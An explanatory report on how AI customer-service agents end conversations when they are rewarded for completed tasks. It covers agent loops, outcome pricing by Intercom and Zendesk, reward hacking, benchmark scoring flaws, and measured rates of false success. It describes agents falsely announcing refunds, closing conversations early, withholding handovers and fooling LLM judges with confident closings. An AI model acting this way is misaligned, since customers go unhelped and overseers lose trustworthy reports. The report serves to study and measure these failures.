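# How AI assistants should end conversations when they are rewarded for completed tasks

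## How a service conversation ends

Many companies now let AI agents answer their customers. An agent here is a language model that uses software tools in a loop, so it can look up an order, issue a refund or pass the chat to an employee as well as write replies. Its work on a request ends when it closes the conversation, hands it over or openly stops, or when the customer leaves. Companies count these endings. A completion metric is any count of finished tasks that someone uses to train, rank or pay for an agent. Under such a metric, any ending that is counted as a finished task is rewarded, whether or not the customer got what they came for.

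Take a customer who writes to an online clothes shop with two requests. She has sent back a coat and wants her $120. She has also moved, and an order that has not shipped yet needs the new delivery address. Her conversation could end in any of these ways:

| Ending | Refund in the shop's records | New address in the records | What she believes as she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both requests done | Yes | Yes | Both are settled, and she is right |
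| Refund done, address forgotten | Yes | No | The refund is settled, and probably the address too |
| Refund announced but never issued | No | Yes | Both are settled, and she is wrong |
| Handover to an employee | Not yet | Not yet | A person is taking over |
| She gives up | No | No | Nobody has helped her |

Of the five endings, only the handover reaches an employee. A company that judged its agent by containment, the share of conversations that never reach an employee, would count the other four as good, including the one in which the customer closed the window in frustration. Reading the closing messages would do little to correct this, because the agent can write "your refund has been issued" whether or not the refund exists.

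*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on cases much like hers, in a simulated shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, where a second language model plays the customer. The agent has six tools that read the shop's records and seven that change them. Before making a change, it must identify the customer, check the order's status, list the details of the change and get an explicit yes. It may handle several requests from one customer, and it must transfer the customer to a human if, and only if, its tools can't handle the request. Under rules like these, the refund and the address update are separate changes to the records, so one can go through without the other.

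### The agent loop and what stops it

The steps below follow *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, using the coat as the example.

1. The program around the model sends it the customer's message, the shop's instructions, a description of each tool and everything written so far.
2. The model produces text, a request to use a tool, or both. Here it might ask for the record of the coat order.
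3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the history: delivered, $120, paid by card.
4. The model reads the longer history and produces its next output, and the cycle repeats.
5. When the model produces a reply with no tool request in it, the loop ends and the reply goes out.

None of these steps compares the customer's requests with the shop's records. After the refund tool returns its result, the model can either call the address tool or write "Your $120 is on its way". If it writes that sentence, the loop stops because the reply contains no tool call, and the old address stays on the order.

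OpenAI's *Running agents* gives the same rule for the company's toolkit, that a final output is text of the expected type with no tool calls. It also treats one full run of the loop as a single turn in a chat, so the conversation can continue after the loop ends. The customer can write back, "And my address?", and the loop starts again. If she leaves instead, the conversation ends with the last reply, even though no one chose it as the ending.

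Simulated customers also left too early. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes correcting this in τ²-bench by instructing the simulated customers that agreeing to an action does not complete it, and that they must wait until the agent reports the outcome. Real customers get no such instructions, so someone who has typed "yes, refund it to my card" may well think the matter is closed.

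A reply without a tool request is one stop signal. Another, used in some systems, is a call to a tool that declares the task finished. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes two signals in the coding assistant Copilot, one sent whenever the loop ends and another sent only if the model calls a tool named task_complete. When Copilot works unattended and the loop ends without that call, the program inserts a message telling the model that it has not finished, and the loop restarts. The message also tells the model not to declare completion too soon, but to make decisions if questions are open, try to resolve any errors, and do any remaining steps. None of these instructions, as GitHub lists them, covers a task the agent can't complete. If a service agent's refund tool kept failing, the same message could push the agent toward retrying endlessly or declaring the task finished anyway.

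Conversations also commonly stop when they reach a limit on turns or spending. Anthropic's kit sets neither limit by default. In OpenAI's kit, exceeding the turn limit raises an error, which a developer can replace with a message to the user. In OpenAI's sample message, the agent says it could not finish within the limit and asks for a narrower request. This is close to an honest stop, in which the agent plainly states what it did not do and what the customer can do next.

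*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined where the signal to continue or stop comes from in 17 widely used agent frameworks, the ready-made programs that developers use to run such loops. In 13 of them, the model generates the signal. According to the paper, six of those, including the ready-made agent in LangGraph, stop when a reply has no tool call, three have a finish tool, two look for a set phrase in the text, and two do not document the form. In three others (LlamaIndex, Dify and Semantic Kernel), the framework's own code decides, based on a typed event, a condition or a count of rounds. Wang and colleagues left CrewAI unclassified because its documentation gave a cap on rounds but no rule for normal completion.

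They chose the 17 for coverage rather than sampling them, so the figure does not show what share of deployed service agents work this way, but it does show that leaving the decision to the model is ordinary practice. In separate experiments, they found that almost every model they tested reported its progress reliably at some stages of a task and unreliably at others.

Status labels can make a stopped run look like a completed task. Anthropic's kit labels a normal stop "success". Wang and colleagues read the source code of OpenHands, a coding agent, and found that a text reply with no tool call sets the run's status to FINISHED, which the code describes as having completed the current task. A separate detector can assign the status STUCK, but an agent that stops halfway through a task and replies without calling a tool is still marked FINISHED. A company that fed these labels directly into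 a completion metric would count stopped runs as completed tasks, even if the work was unfinished.

### Reward and reward hacking

An agent can forget an address through plain error. Training can also make bad endings more likely, and the mechanism needs three terms.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, and a training program assigns its behaviour a number, called a reward, that is higher for results the designers want. The program then adjusts the model toward behaviour that received more reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking the mug.

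Reward hacking means increasing a reward without doing the work the reward was supposed to measure. A robot rewarded for how little clutter is visible can learn to hide things under tables. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues (2022), in which a reward function is hackable if optimizing it can decrease the true reward.

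Suppose 100 customers bring the shop the same two requests, and training gives the agent one point for every conversation that ends with no employee involved and no further question from the customer. (This is an assumed resolution, which some sellers of agents also bill for.) One agent completes 80 cases and hands the other 20 to employees, who finish them. It earns 80 points, and all 100 customers get what they asked for. Another agent completes 60 cases but tells all 100 customers that it succeeded. If the 40 customers it misled believe it and ask nothing further, it earns 100 points, although only 60 customers get what they asked for. Training on this reward favours the second agent, even though no code explicitly rewards deception.

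τ²-bench scores its retail tasks differently. The program compares the database at the end with the state that a correct solution would have produced, so announcing the refund earns nothing. The designer's choice of what to read, the conversation or the records, decides which shortcuts pay.

Not every false announcement is reward hacking, though. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering agents, counts an attempt to exploit the scoring only when the agent's commands show that purpose, and records false claims of success separately. The distinction matters for service agents too, since a false "refund issued" may come from a misread tool result. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines coding agents that kept working on blocked tasks and sometimes claimed success without support. It attributes the persistence to training for completion. That is plausible, but the experiments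 vary the obstacle and the agent's tools, not the training, so they cannot show whether training is the cause.

### Bad endings and their opposites

A false success occurs when an agent says a task is done but the system's records show it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that confirms a $686 refund that does not appear in the database. Advani contrasts this with honest failure, where the agent admits it cannot do the task or transfers the customer. Telling the two apart requires checking both what the agent said and the records.

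The forgotten address is an example of premature closure, in which a conversation ends while a request is still open and could be met with more work or a handover. Catalogues of failures across many kinds of agents include closely related faults. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists "premature termination", and *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes "Stopping Too Early" among 36 kinds of exception drawn from 55 studies. These listings do not show how common the fault is in service chats.

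An agent can close a conversation prematurely without saying anything false. If a customer asks for a refund and an address change, "Your $120 is on its way" may be true even though the address hasn't been changed. If the agent adds "you're all set", the ending is also a false success. Premature closure and false success are hard to tell apart automatically. Advani labelled failed τ²-bench runs by matching phrases in the closing message. That method could label a true statement about the refund a false success, because the run as a whole failed and the message claimed something was complete. A hand check of 200 runs agreed with the labels about nine times in ten, so mislabelling is uncommon overall, but two-part requests are prone to it.

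Withheld handover means that the agent keeps a conversation it should have passed to a person. For example, the agent might go on suggesting help articles when a refund needs a manager's approval. If the customer then stops typing, the record may not show whether she gave up or left for an unrelated reason. Whether the agent was at fault depends on what it could still have done and whether she had asked for a person.

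Each of these faults has an opposite, and a company that overcorrects for one will produce the other. An agent may needlessly hand over a request it could have met, so that the customer waits in a queue for an address change that takes one tool call. An agent can also prolong a conversation by continuing to act after the job is done, which Bi and colleagues call a "termination miss", or by continuing to try after it has found that it cannot succeed.

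For each blocked coding task, Chen and colleagues mark the step at which the agent has seen enough to know that only outside help will work. Handing over before that step without a reasonable attempt at recovery is premature, and continuing after it is over-persistence. By the same standard, the shop's assistant should retry a refund tool that times out once, but hand the conversation to a person if the tool returns "manager approval required". Trying a tenth time would be a withheld handover, even if the assistant never says anything false.

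In tests, giving agents a tool for asking a human cut the share of runs that used all their allowed steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. It also led agents to hand over a few tasks that a retry would have solved. This tradeoff looks very good for most of the models, though a blocked software repair is a more clear-cut case than an upset customer who has only part of an order number.

Language models also differ widely in how readily they pass a decision to a human. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimated the threshold each model implicitly applied and found a gap of 25 percentage points between two sizes of the same Qwen3.5 model, and of 38 between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. The tests used simple two-way predictions with fixed, known costs, so these figures will not carry over to a shop. Differences between models probably will, so a company that switches to a newer or larger model may change how often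 its customers reach a person, even if it keeps the same handover rules.

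## What completion metrics count and what they reward

Completion metrics differ mostly in how they count a customer who leaves without responding. Suppose the agent tells the customer with the coat that her $120 will reach her card within five working days, and she just closes the window.

| Metric | Does her conversation count as a success? |
|---|---|
| Containment | Yes, because no employee took part |
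| Assumed resolution | Yes, because she had an answer and did not ask for more |
| Confirmed resolution | No, because she did not say that the answer helped |
| Verified resolution, with an AI reviewer | Yes, if the reviewer reads the chat and judges that it met her request |
| Verified resolution, with a state check | Yes, if the refund is in the shop's records |

Containment is the loosest of these metrics. It would count her even if the agent had only asked for an order number and she had got tired of looking for it. Assumed resolution at least requires the agent to have given an answer. Confirmed resolution leaves out customers who don't reply, including those who got what they needed. It can also count a failed request as resolved, since a customer may say "thanks" for a refund that does not exist. A state check would catch that, but it only works for requests that leave a record in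 a database, which a question about how to wash the coat does not.

### What Fin charges for

Fin is a customer-service agent from the company formerly called Intercom. Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of the company in September 2026 and reported that the company had more than 30,000 business customers and that Fin's average resolution rate was 76%.

Under Intercom's published rules for its AI agent, Fin, a business pays $0.99 per outcome in chat and email, at most once per conversation. For ordinary support questions, the outcome is a resolution, which can be confirmed or assumed. A reply such as "Ok thanks" is enough to confirm one. If the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without requesting further help, Intercom assumes a resolution and charges the same price. Sher described the same price and treatment of silence in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* before the purchase.

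Intercom says a business pays the $0.99 fee if a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and just leaves. The business does not pay if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to an employee, and Intercom recommends setting up rules that make this happen sooner. So whether the business is charged normally depends on whether the customer expresses the frustration before leaving.

Two rules limit when Intercom charges for a customer's silence. If the customer returns to the same conversation and asks for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even if that happens in a later billing period. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replied, Intercom treats the conversation as abandoned and charges nothing.

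Both rules are sensible but narrower than they first look. As Intercom words it, the deduction applies only when a customer returns to the *same* conversation, not when she opens a new chat the next morning or phones the shop. Under the rule on clarifying questions, the fee depends on the form of the last message. If a customer with two open returns asks where her refund is, then leaves without answering the assistant's reply, "Which order do you mean?" earns nothing, while a general paragraph about how long refunds take earns $0.99, even though the question was the better reply.

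Intercom charges nothing when Fin escalates by default, for instance because it couldn't answer or because the customer asked for a person. It does charge $0.99 for a "Procedure handoff", in which Fin carries out a step-by-step procedure written by the business that ends by passing the customer to a team or an automated workflow. Intercom states that an explicit request for a human, at any point, means no charge. But some businesses set Fin to collect information before the transfer. If a customer asks for a person and then stops replying when Fin asks those questions, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it, even though the customer never reached a person.

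On the phone, Fin costs $1.99 per outcome, and the rule for silence is even broader. A call counts as a resolution if the caller asks a question, receives at least one answer and is then disconnected for any reason, which seems to include a dropped line. There is no charge for callers who ask for a person, including those who hang up during the transfer.

The 76% average therefore includes both people who said they were helped and people who left. Salesforce didn't separate the two groups, so readers can't tell from the average how many customers Fin helped.

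### Zendesk's three tiers

Since May 18, 2026, Zendesk, which sells help-desk software and its own AI agents, has sorted its agents' conversations into tiers. After 72 hours with no follow-up from the customer, a language model judges from the text of the conversation whether the agent resolved the request satisfactorily.

| Tier | What happened | Does the business pay for a resolution? | Part of the reported rate? |
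|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted escalation | The agent helped, then an employee finished | No | No |
| Contained | No employee and no follow-up, but the conversation did not pass the AI check | No | Yes, since May 2026 |
| Verified | No employee and no follow-up, and the conversation passed the AI check | Yes | Yes |

Zendesk (2026) announced that its automated resolution rate, previously the share of all conversations that were verified as resolved, would also include contained resolutions. It warned customers that their rate might rise as a result. Zendesk accurately describes a contained resolution as a meaningful request that the agent handled without human involvement or follow-up, but in practice this tier holds the conversations for which the AI check did not find a satisfactory resolution.

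Zendesk also remapped up to two years of past conversations to the new categories. This keeps the trend line consistent, but last year's rate may now appear higher than it did at the time. The dashboard shows the two tiers separately, so readers can still calculate the stricter rate by dividing verified conversations by the total.

In May 2026, Zendesk also stopped charging for automatic replies to customers' messages. Under its earlier rules, such a reply could count as a billable resolution simply because nobody had responded to it for 72 hours.

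The reliability of a "verified" label depends on the reviewer, which reads the text but not the shop's records. An LLM judge of this general kind can be very lenient. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found that one judge passed 92.3% of the simulated airline and retail service episodes that the test's own scoring had failed. Zendesk's reviewer is a different system and may well do better.

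### A thousand conversations

A reported resolution rate can rise while service gets worse. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations in a month. It passes 400 customers to employees, who solve all their problems. The other 600 leave without asking for more help, and the company counts them as resolved, although the agent helped only 480 of them and 120 gave up. The company reports a resolution rate of 60%, but the true rate is 48%. If some of the 400 had given up before reaching an employee, the reported rate would have been higher, even though fewer customers had their problems solved.

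The next month, the agent receives the same 1,000 requests, but someone has adjusted it so that it no longer offers to transfer 80 of the people it used to hand over. Instead, it gives each of them another answer that doesn't solve their problem. Of these 80 people, 40 insist on talking to a person and get to do so, and the other 40 leave.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as resolved | 600 | 640 |
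| Solved by the agent | 480 | 480 |
| Counted as resolved but unhelped | 120 | 160 |
| Passed to employees and solved | 400 | 360 |
| Reported resolution rate | 60% | 64% |
| True resolution rate | 48% | 48% |
| Customers helped by anyone | 880 | 840 |

The agent is no better at its job, and 40 fewer customers got help. On a dashboard, though, the second month looks like progress.

If none of the 40 customers returns to the same conversation, the monthly bill at Fin's chat price rises from $594.00 to $633.60. The company might not mind, because if an employee's time costs it $5 per conversation, it has saved $200 in wages for $39.60 in extra fees. The 40 customers bear the loss, which costs the company money only if they come back angry, dispute the payment with their bank or shop elsewhere. The buyer's self-interest is therefore a weaker safeguard than it might seem, at least in that month.

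Under Zendesk's scheme, the result depends on how accurate the AI check is. A perfect check would put 480 conversations in the verified tier in both months, so the bill would stay the same and the vendor would gain nothing from the missing handovers. The old rate would also stay at 48%, but the new rate would rise from 60% to 64% because the 40 new failures would land in the contained tier. A check that missed most of the failures would put them in the verified tier and raise the bill.

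### Why closing pays better than handing over

Suppose the agent in this example can either give a final answer and close the conversation or pass the customer to an employee. Let *p* be the chance that its answer solves the problem, and let *s* be the chance that a customer whose problem it has not solved leaves quietly anyway. A counted resolution is worth 1 and a handover is worth 0.

Closing can earn the point in two ways. With probability *p*, the answer works and the customer leaves content. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and then a share *s* of customers leave without complaint, which the metric can't tell apart from success. So the expected reward is:

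closing: *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*

handover: 0

Under this metric, closing has a higher expected score than handing over unless both *p* and *s* are zero. Even an attempt that is very unlikely to work can't lower the agent's score, since a customer who objects and demands a person leaves the agent with zero, the same score as an immediate handover.

Suppose an employee could solve the customer's problem. An immediate handover would then certainly help her. If the agent closes the conversation instead, she gets help if the answer works or if she objects and reaches a person. She goes without help if the answer fails and she doesn't object, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)*s*. The same term appears in the agent's reward, so each time the agent is rewarded for a failure that counts as a success, a customer misses help she would otherwise have had.

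Suppose a refund needs a manager's approval, so the agent has a 10% chance of settling it alone, and 60% of unhelped customers leave quietly. Over 100 such customers, closing the conversations earns 64 points, 10 from settled refunds and 54 from customers who leave quietly without help. Handing the customers over earns no points.

Raising *p* by a small amount increases the reward by 1 − *s* times that amount, and raising *s* increases it by 1 − *p* times as much. When *s* is larger than *p*, making unhelped customers quieter therefore increases the reward more than solving more problems, provided the two are equally easy to change. For hard requests, *s* will often be larger because *p* is low. Most of the many ways to raise *s* don't look like cheating. A confident tone probably raises it, as do a handover option two menus deep and the announcement of a refund that nobody issued.

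A rule that cancels the charge when the customer returns makes failures less profitable. If a fraction *r* of the customers who leave quietly trigger a cancellation, closing earns *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*(1 − *r*). With *r* at one half, the 64 points fall to 37. But closing still earns at least *p* and a handover earns zero, so the agent has no reason to hand over. To give it one, either a handover must earn something or the penalty for a bad closure must exceed the fee it brought in.

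Fin's Procedure handoffs are an example of the first. Intercom earns $0.99 for a handoff, the same as for a resolution, and the payment is certain. Where a business has written such a procedure, Intercom therefore has no financial reason to keep the customer with the agent. It has an incentive instead to hand over requests that the agent could have met, but this is restrained because the business, not Intercom, decides where the procedure ends in a handoff.

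The formula describes an incentive for whoever benefits from the count, which is not necessarily the model. A deployed model doesn't receive the $0.99 fee. The incentive can still affect the model if the vendor trains it on counted resolutions, or through the people who write its instructions and set its thresholds. The formula also covers only a single conversation, while vendors have contracts to renew. Intercom escalates frustrated customers for free by default, giving up fees that would be worth pursuing under the formula, so the formula is a poor guide to what any particular company does. It is more useful for predicting what will happen if people monitor only the rate.

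### Paying for the measurable part of a job

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) models a general version of this problem, in which a worker divides effort between several tasks and the employer can measure some better than others. In the simplest case, there are two tasks and the employer can measure only one. A bonus for the measured task leads the worker to do more of it and, if both tasks draw on the same time and attention, less of the other. One of the paper's examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, and who neglects curiosity and creative thinking because the test doesn't measure them.

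In their model, the best bonus rate is also proportional to B₁ − *k*B₂. Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one, and *k* is the amount of effort the unmeasured task loses for each unit the measured task gains. If the two tasks compete one for one and matter equally, the best rate is zero, and the employer does better with a flat wage. Paying a bonus for the measured task can therefore be a mistake even when the task is valuable and perfectly measurable.

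A service agent is measured on finishing conversations without an employee, but not on noticing which customers need a person and making sure that none of them leaves with nothing. These tasks compete directly, because every customer the agent keeps is one it did not pass to an employee.

Holmström and Milgrom's model does not fit the service case perfectly. A language model does not ration its working hours as a teacher does, so the tradeoff shows up mainly in what the vendor's engineers work on and what training rewards. The service case is also worse in that a count of quiet departures can go up without anyone doing more useful work, as it did in the second month of the example. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the measured task is real work, so the employer at least gets more of something useful.

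### The case for outcome pricing

These problems don't make outcome pricing a bad idea, because the alternatives have faults too. Software companies have usually charged per user or per licence, and AI companies often charge by the amount of text their models process. Vendors who charge in these ways earn as much from a useless conversation as from a useful one, or more if the useless one runs longer. Under outcome pricing, the vendor pays for the computing power used in each failed attempt that ends in a complaint or a handover, and earns nothing from it. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* bases its case for Zendesk's scheme mainly on the risk that the vendor may not recover its costs. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* also says that paying for verified resolutions aligns the commercial model with business outcomes.

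The algebra supports them up to a point. If a vendor earns a fixed fee per conversation, raising *p* adds nothing to its income from that conversation. Under outcome pricing, it adds 1 − *s* for each unit of *p*. This rewards the vendor for solving problems, and the reward is large if few unhelped customers leave quietly. Anything that makes silence less profitable strengthens the reward, as Intercom's deductions do. Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* describes two layers of validation that have the same effect. Rules first confirm that the customer made a genuine support request, and then an AI assesses the whole conversation.

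Zendesk introduced pricing by automated resolution in August 2024, and by March 2026, two months before the new tiers, it was already using a language model to verify those resolutions. TechRadar therefore also overstates the scheme's novelty when it calls it a first for a company like Zendesk. Zendesk verifies the work it bills for with its own evaluation model, so the verification isn't independent in the usual sense, though TechRadar calls it that. Buyers have some recourse. Intercom, for example, lets businesses look up every conversation that produced a charge, and a shop that compared fifty of those with its refund records would soon know whether to trust the rest.

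Under outcome pricing, a vendor earns nothing for a good handover, just as it earns nothing for a failed attempt. Yet an agent that identifies the customer, finds the order, sees that the refund needs approval and passes all of this to an employee has done useful work. Zendesk calls this an assisted escalation. A fixed fee per conversation would pay the vendor the same whether the agent closed the request or handed it over. Outcome pricing therefore works best for requests that an agent can settle alone and worst for those that should go to a person.

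### Tests that reward doing nothing

Metrics that count a customer's silence as success reward AI agents for keeping customers from reaching employees. Tests of AI agents can have a similar flaw if they count the agent's own silence as success.

The best-known case is τ-bench, the 2024 predecessor of τ²-bench. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a simulated customer might ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking, find that the rules forbid the refund, and refuse. Because a correct refusal doesn't change the database, the test counts an unchanged database as success on these tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that looks up nothing and returns an empty reply also passes. In their audit, this do-nothing agent passed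 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when the test came out, had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

Several newer models also scored below the do-nothing agent. On the same 50 airline tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 but 30% for GPT-5 at its medium setting and 16% for GPT-4.1, all running in the same general-purpose agent program. A higher score doesn't make the do-nothing agent more useful to an airline, since it fails every customer whose request was possible. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a later page from the same leaderboard, also lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, including contradictory policies and wrong answer keys, which can cause an agent to fail even when it does the right thing.

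The test gave a careful refusal and an empty reply the same mark. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) gives the example of a request to cancel and refund a ticket. An agent that checks the ticket and explains that it is non-refundable gets no more credit than one that immediately returns an empty reply. If a company trained an agent on that score, an agent that stopped honestly would earn nothing extra for giving the explanation the customer needs.

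Later versions fixed a lot. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports that success on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks depends on the final database and on whether the agent told the customer the essential information. Barres and colleagues also added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has tools too, so the agent has to guide the customer through a repair. In March 2026, they released *τ³-Bench*, which corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks across the older domains and tightened the criteria for passing.

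Even after these repairs, an agent that does nothing can pass nearly half of the roughly 50 airline tasks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited 146 airline and banking tasks from the updated test by running deliberately wrong attempts against the official scoring. In 24 tasks, all from the airline set, the reference solution changes nothing in the database. For 23 of those, the task also lists no information that the agent must give the customer, so doing nothing earns full marks.

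The same audit found a scoring flaw that matters more for premature closure. On 33 other tasks, the scoring rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one near miss, an attempt that left out a required step or got one detail slightly wrong. It rejected 53% of the near misses on those tasks on average, so an agent that issued the refund but forgot the address would have a fair chance of passing a task like that. On the other 89 tasks, the scoring rejected every near miss and accepted harmless variations on the correct solution.

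A more promising design pairs each impossible task with a version in which the same request can be completed. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) did this for 96 blocked retail service tasks. Some lack an ordinary prerequisite or need an operation that the tools don't support, some demand two outcomes that can't both hold, and some have an obstacle that the agent can find only by looking up the right record. An agent that never acts fails all the feasible tasks, and one that always forces a change through fails the blocked ones, so to pass both tasks in a pair, an agent has to find out whether each request can be completed.

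## How often agents wrongly report that work is done

Advani examined 9,876 simulated service conversations from τ²-bench's public leaderboard and found 616 that ended with the agent claiming success on a task it had failed. These false successes made up 6% of all the conversations and 36% of the 1,730 in which the agent failed. This suggests that about 6% of customers would leave misinformed if real customers resembled the simulated ones. It also shows that agents' reports of their own work are unreliable when the task has failed.

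The agents ran on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. τ²-bench had already marked each conversation as a pass or a fail. For each failure, Advani's program searched the agent's last message for phrases that claim completion ("successfully", "has been", "all set") and phrases that admit failure or announce a transfer ("I cannot", "unable to process", "I'm sorry"). Advani counted a message with only completion phrases as a false success, and one with only failure or transfer phrases as an honest failure. There were 753 honest failures. Another 361 messages had both kinds of phrase or neither, and Advani called them ambiguous.

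This method can mislabel a true statement as false when the conversation failed for another reason, though Advani's hand check suggests this is uncommon. The check left out the ambiguous conversations, some of which may also contain false claims. The figure of 616 could therefore be somewhat too high or too low.

The overall rate also hides a very large difference between the test's three domains. The last column below follows from Advani's counts.

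| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | under 1% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

For the shop with the coat and the unsent address, one in ten is the more relevant figure.

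The share of failures that were false successes varied almost as much between models as between domains. It was 13% for GPT-5.2, 30% to 35% for the two Claude models, 40% to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. A model with a high share could still mislead fewer customers than one with a lower share if it failed much less often.

The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers. Advani read this reasoning and found that the model mostly gave reasons why the action should have worked, without looking up whether it had.

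### Why telecom looks different

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, and the simulated customer has to rely on what it reports. In telecom, the customer also has tools and can check whether the phone works. Advani suggests that this keeps agents' reports accurate, because the customer immediately corrects a false claim such as "your data is back."

That is plausible, but Advani offers it as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain of this kind in τ²-bench, it has only 15 false successes, and it differs from the other domains in other ways. Some of the completion phrases are about refunds, reservations and orders, which come up less in a conversation about a phone signal. Twenty of the 114 telecom tasks also require a transfer, and a message announcing one counts as an honest failure.

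τ²-bench has a mode in which the agent works alone, with no customer to object, and ends the run by sending a "done" signal. In a telecom run that Wang and colleagues describe, a GPT model had to restore a fast data connection, defined in the task as at least 200 Mbps. The measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, but the model signalled that it was done, and the program stopped.

In the same mode, GPT-4.1 signalled that it was done but scored zero on 63 of the 114 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on 30. Wang and colleagues caution that a zero score doesn't by itself prove that an agent falsely claimed to have finished. Even so, these results make it hard to believe that telecom tasks are free of the problem.

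When a refund takes five working days to arrive, a retail customer usually can't check it before then and has to rely on the agent's closing message.

Advani also looked for false success outside customer service, in AppWorld, a test in which agents do everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping, music and payments. The models are much older (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder), so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the labels are cleaner, because each agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field when it finishes, and separate tests check its work. Agents had written "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with an entry in that field.

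That figure covers only the two agent designs that ever wrote "fail". The other two wrote "success" every time they recorded a result, 2,602 times in all, so a dashboard that read this field would have shown no failures for them.

When agents failed AppWorld tasks, they falsely reported success most often on the easiest ones, in 88% of failures compared with 70% on the hardest. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely reported success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. The agents that reported success seem to have decided they were done after checking the apps only briefly.

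### Confident closings mislead LLM judges

A company that wants to catch false successes might use another language model to check each conversation. Advani tested five such judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with a confidence rating.

The study scores the judges by AUROC, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. Here, it is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

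No judge scored above 0.65. GPT-4o scored 0.49 on the full conversation, no better than chance. Advani tried giving the judges a checklist, having them review the conversation turn by turn, and removing everything the agent had said. The best result came from cutting the agent's closing message, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.58 to 0.64. In another condition, Sonnet received the task's official specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken, and still scored only 0.63.

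The closing message seems to cause much of the problem. Advani also compared false successes with honest failures, and the judges rated the honest failure worse in roughly 70% to 80% of pairs. An ideal judge would mark both down and have no preference, since both are failures. If a company used such a judge to rank its agents, an agent that admitted it could not issue a refund would tend to score below one that falsely claimed to have issued it.

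These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be better. But the weakness is consistent with the very lenient judge in Im's study, and it matters for any "verified" label based only on the text of a conversation.

### Simple classifiers and the circularity objection

Advani got better results with much simpler programs, classifiers that count words and two-word phrases and learn which ones tend to appear in false successes. On tasks outside the training data, one version reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an even simpler one reached 0.85. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better, at 0.83.

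One objection is that this is circular. Advani used a program to label conversations as false successes based on phrases in the closing message, then trained a classifier on closing messages. The classifier might only have learned to detect the word "successfully".

Advani ran three controls:

- Removing the 30 most useful words and phrases from the classifier's vocabulary lowered its AUROC by only 0.001.
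- Training it on everything except the closing message gave 0.924, against 0.934 for the closing message alone. (In these first two controls, the same tasks could appear in both training and testing, so the scores run higher.)
- In AppWorld, the labels came from the database field and the classifier saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, with no prose at all. It reached 0.95.

The second control is fairly convincing, because a classifier that only repeated the labelling rule would have performed much worse without the text that the rule uses. The third control is weaker than it looks, because the AppWorld data contain no successful runs. The classifier there had to tell false claims from admitted failures, while a company needs to tell false claims from real successes.

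None of the three controls stops a classifier from using the conversation's domain as a shortcut. Telecom supplied 44% of the real successes but only 2% of the false ones, so a classifier that only recognised telecom conversations and treated all others as suspicious would score about 0.71 on that mix. The shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because Advani's classifier also scored 0.83 on the smaller judge-graded sample, which Advani balanced across domains. But when Advani trained the classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83. A shop would therefore have to label some of its own conversations before relying on such a classifier.

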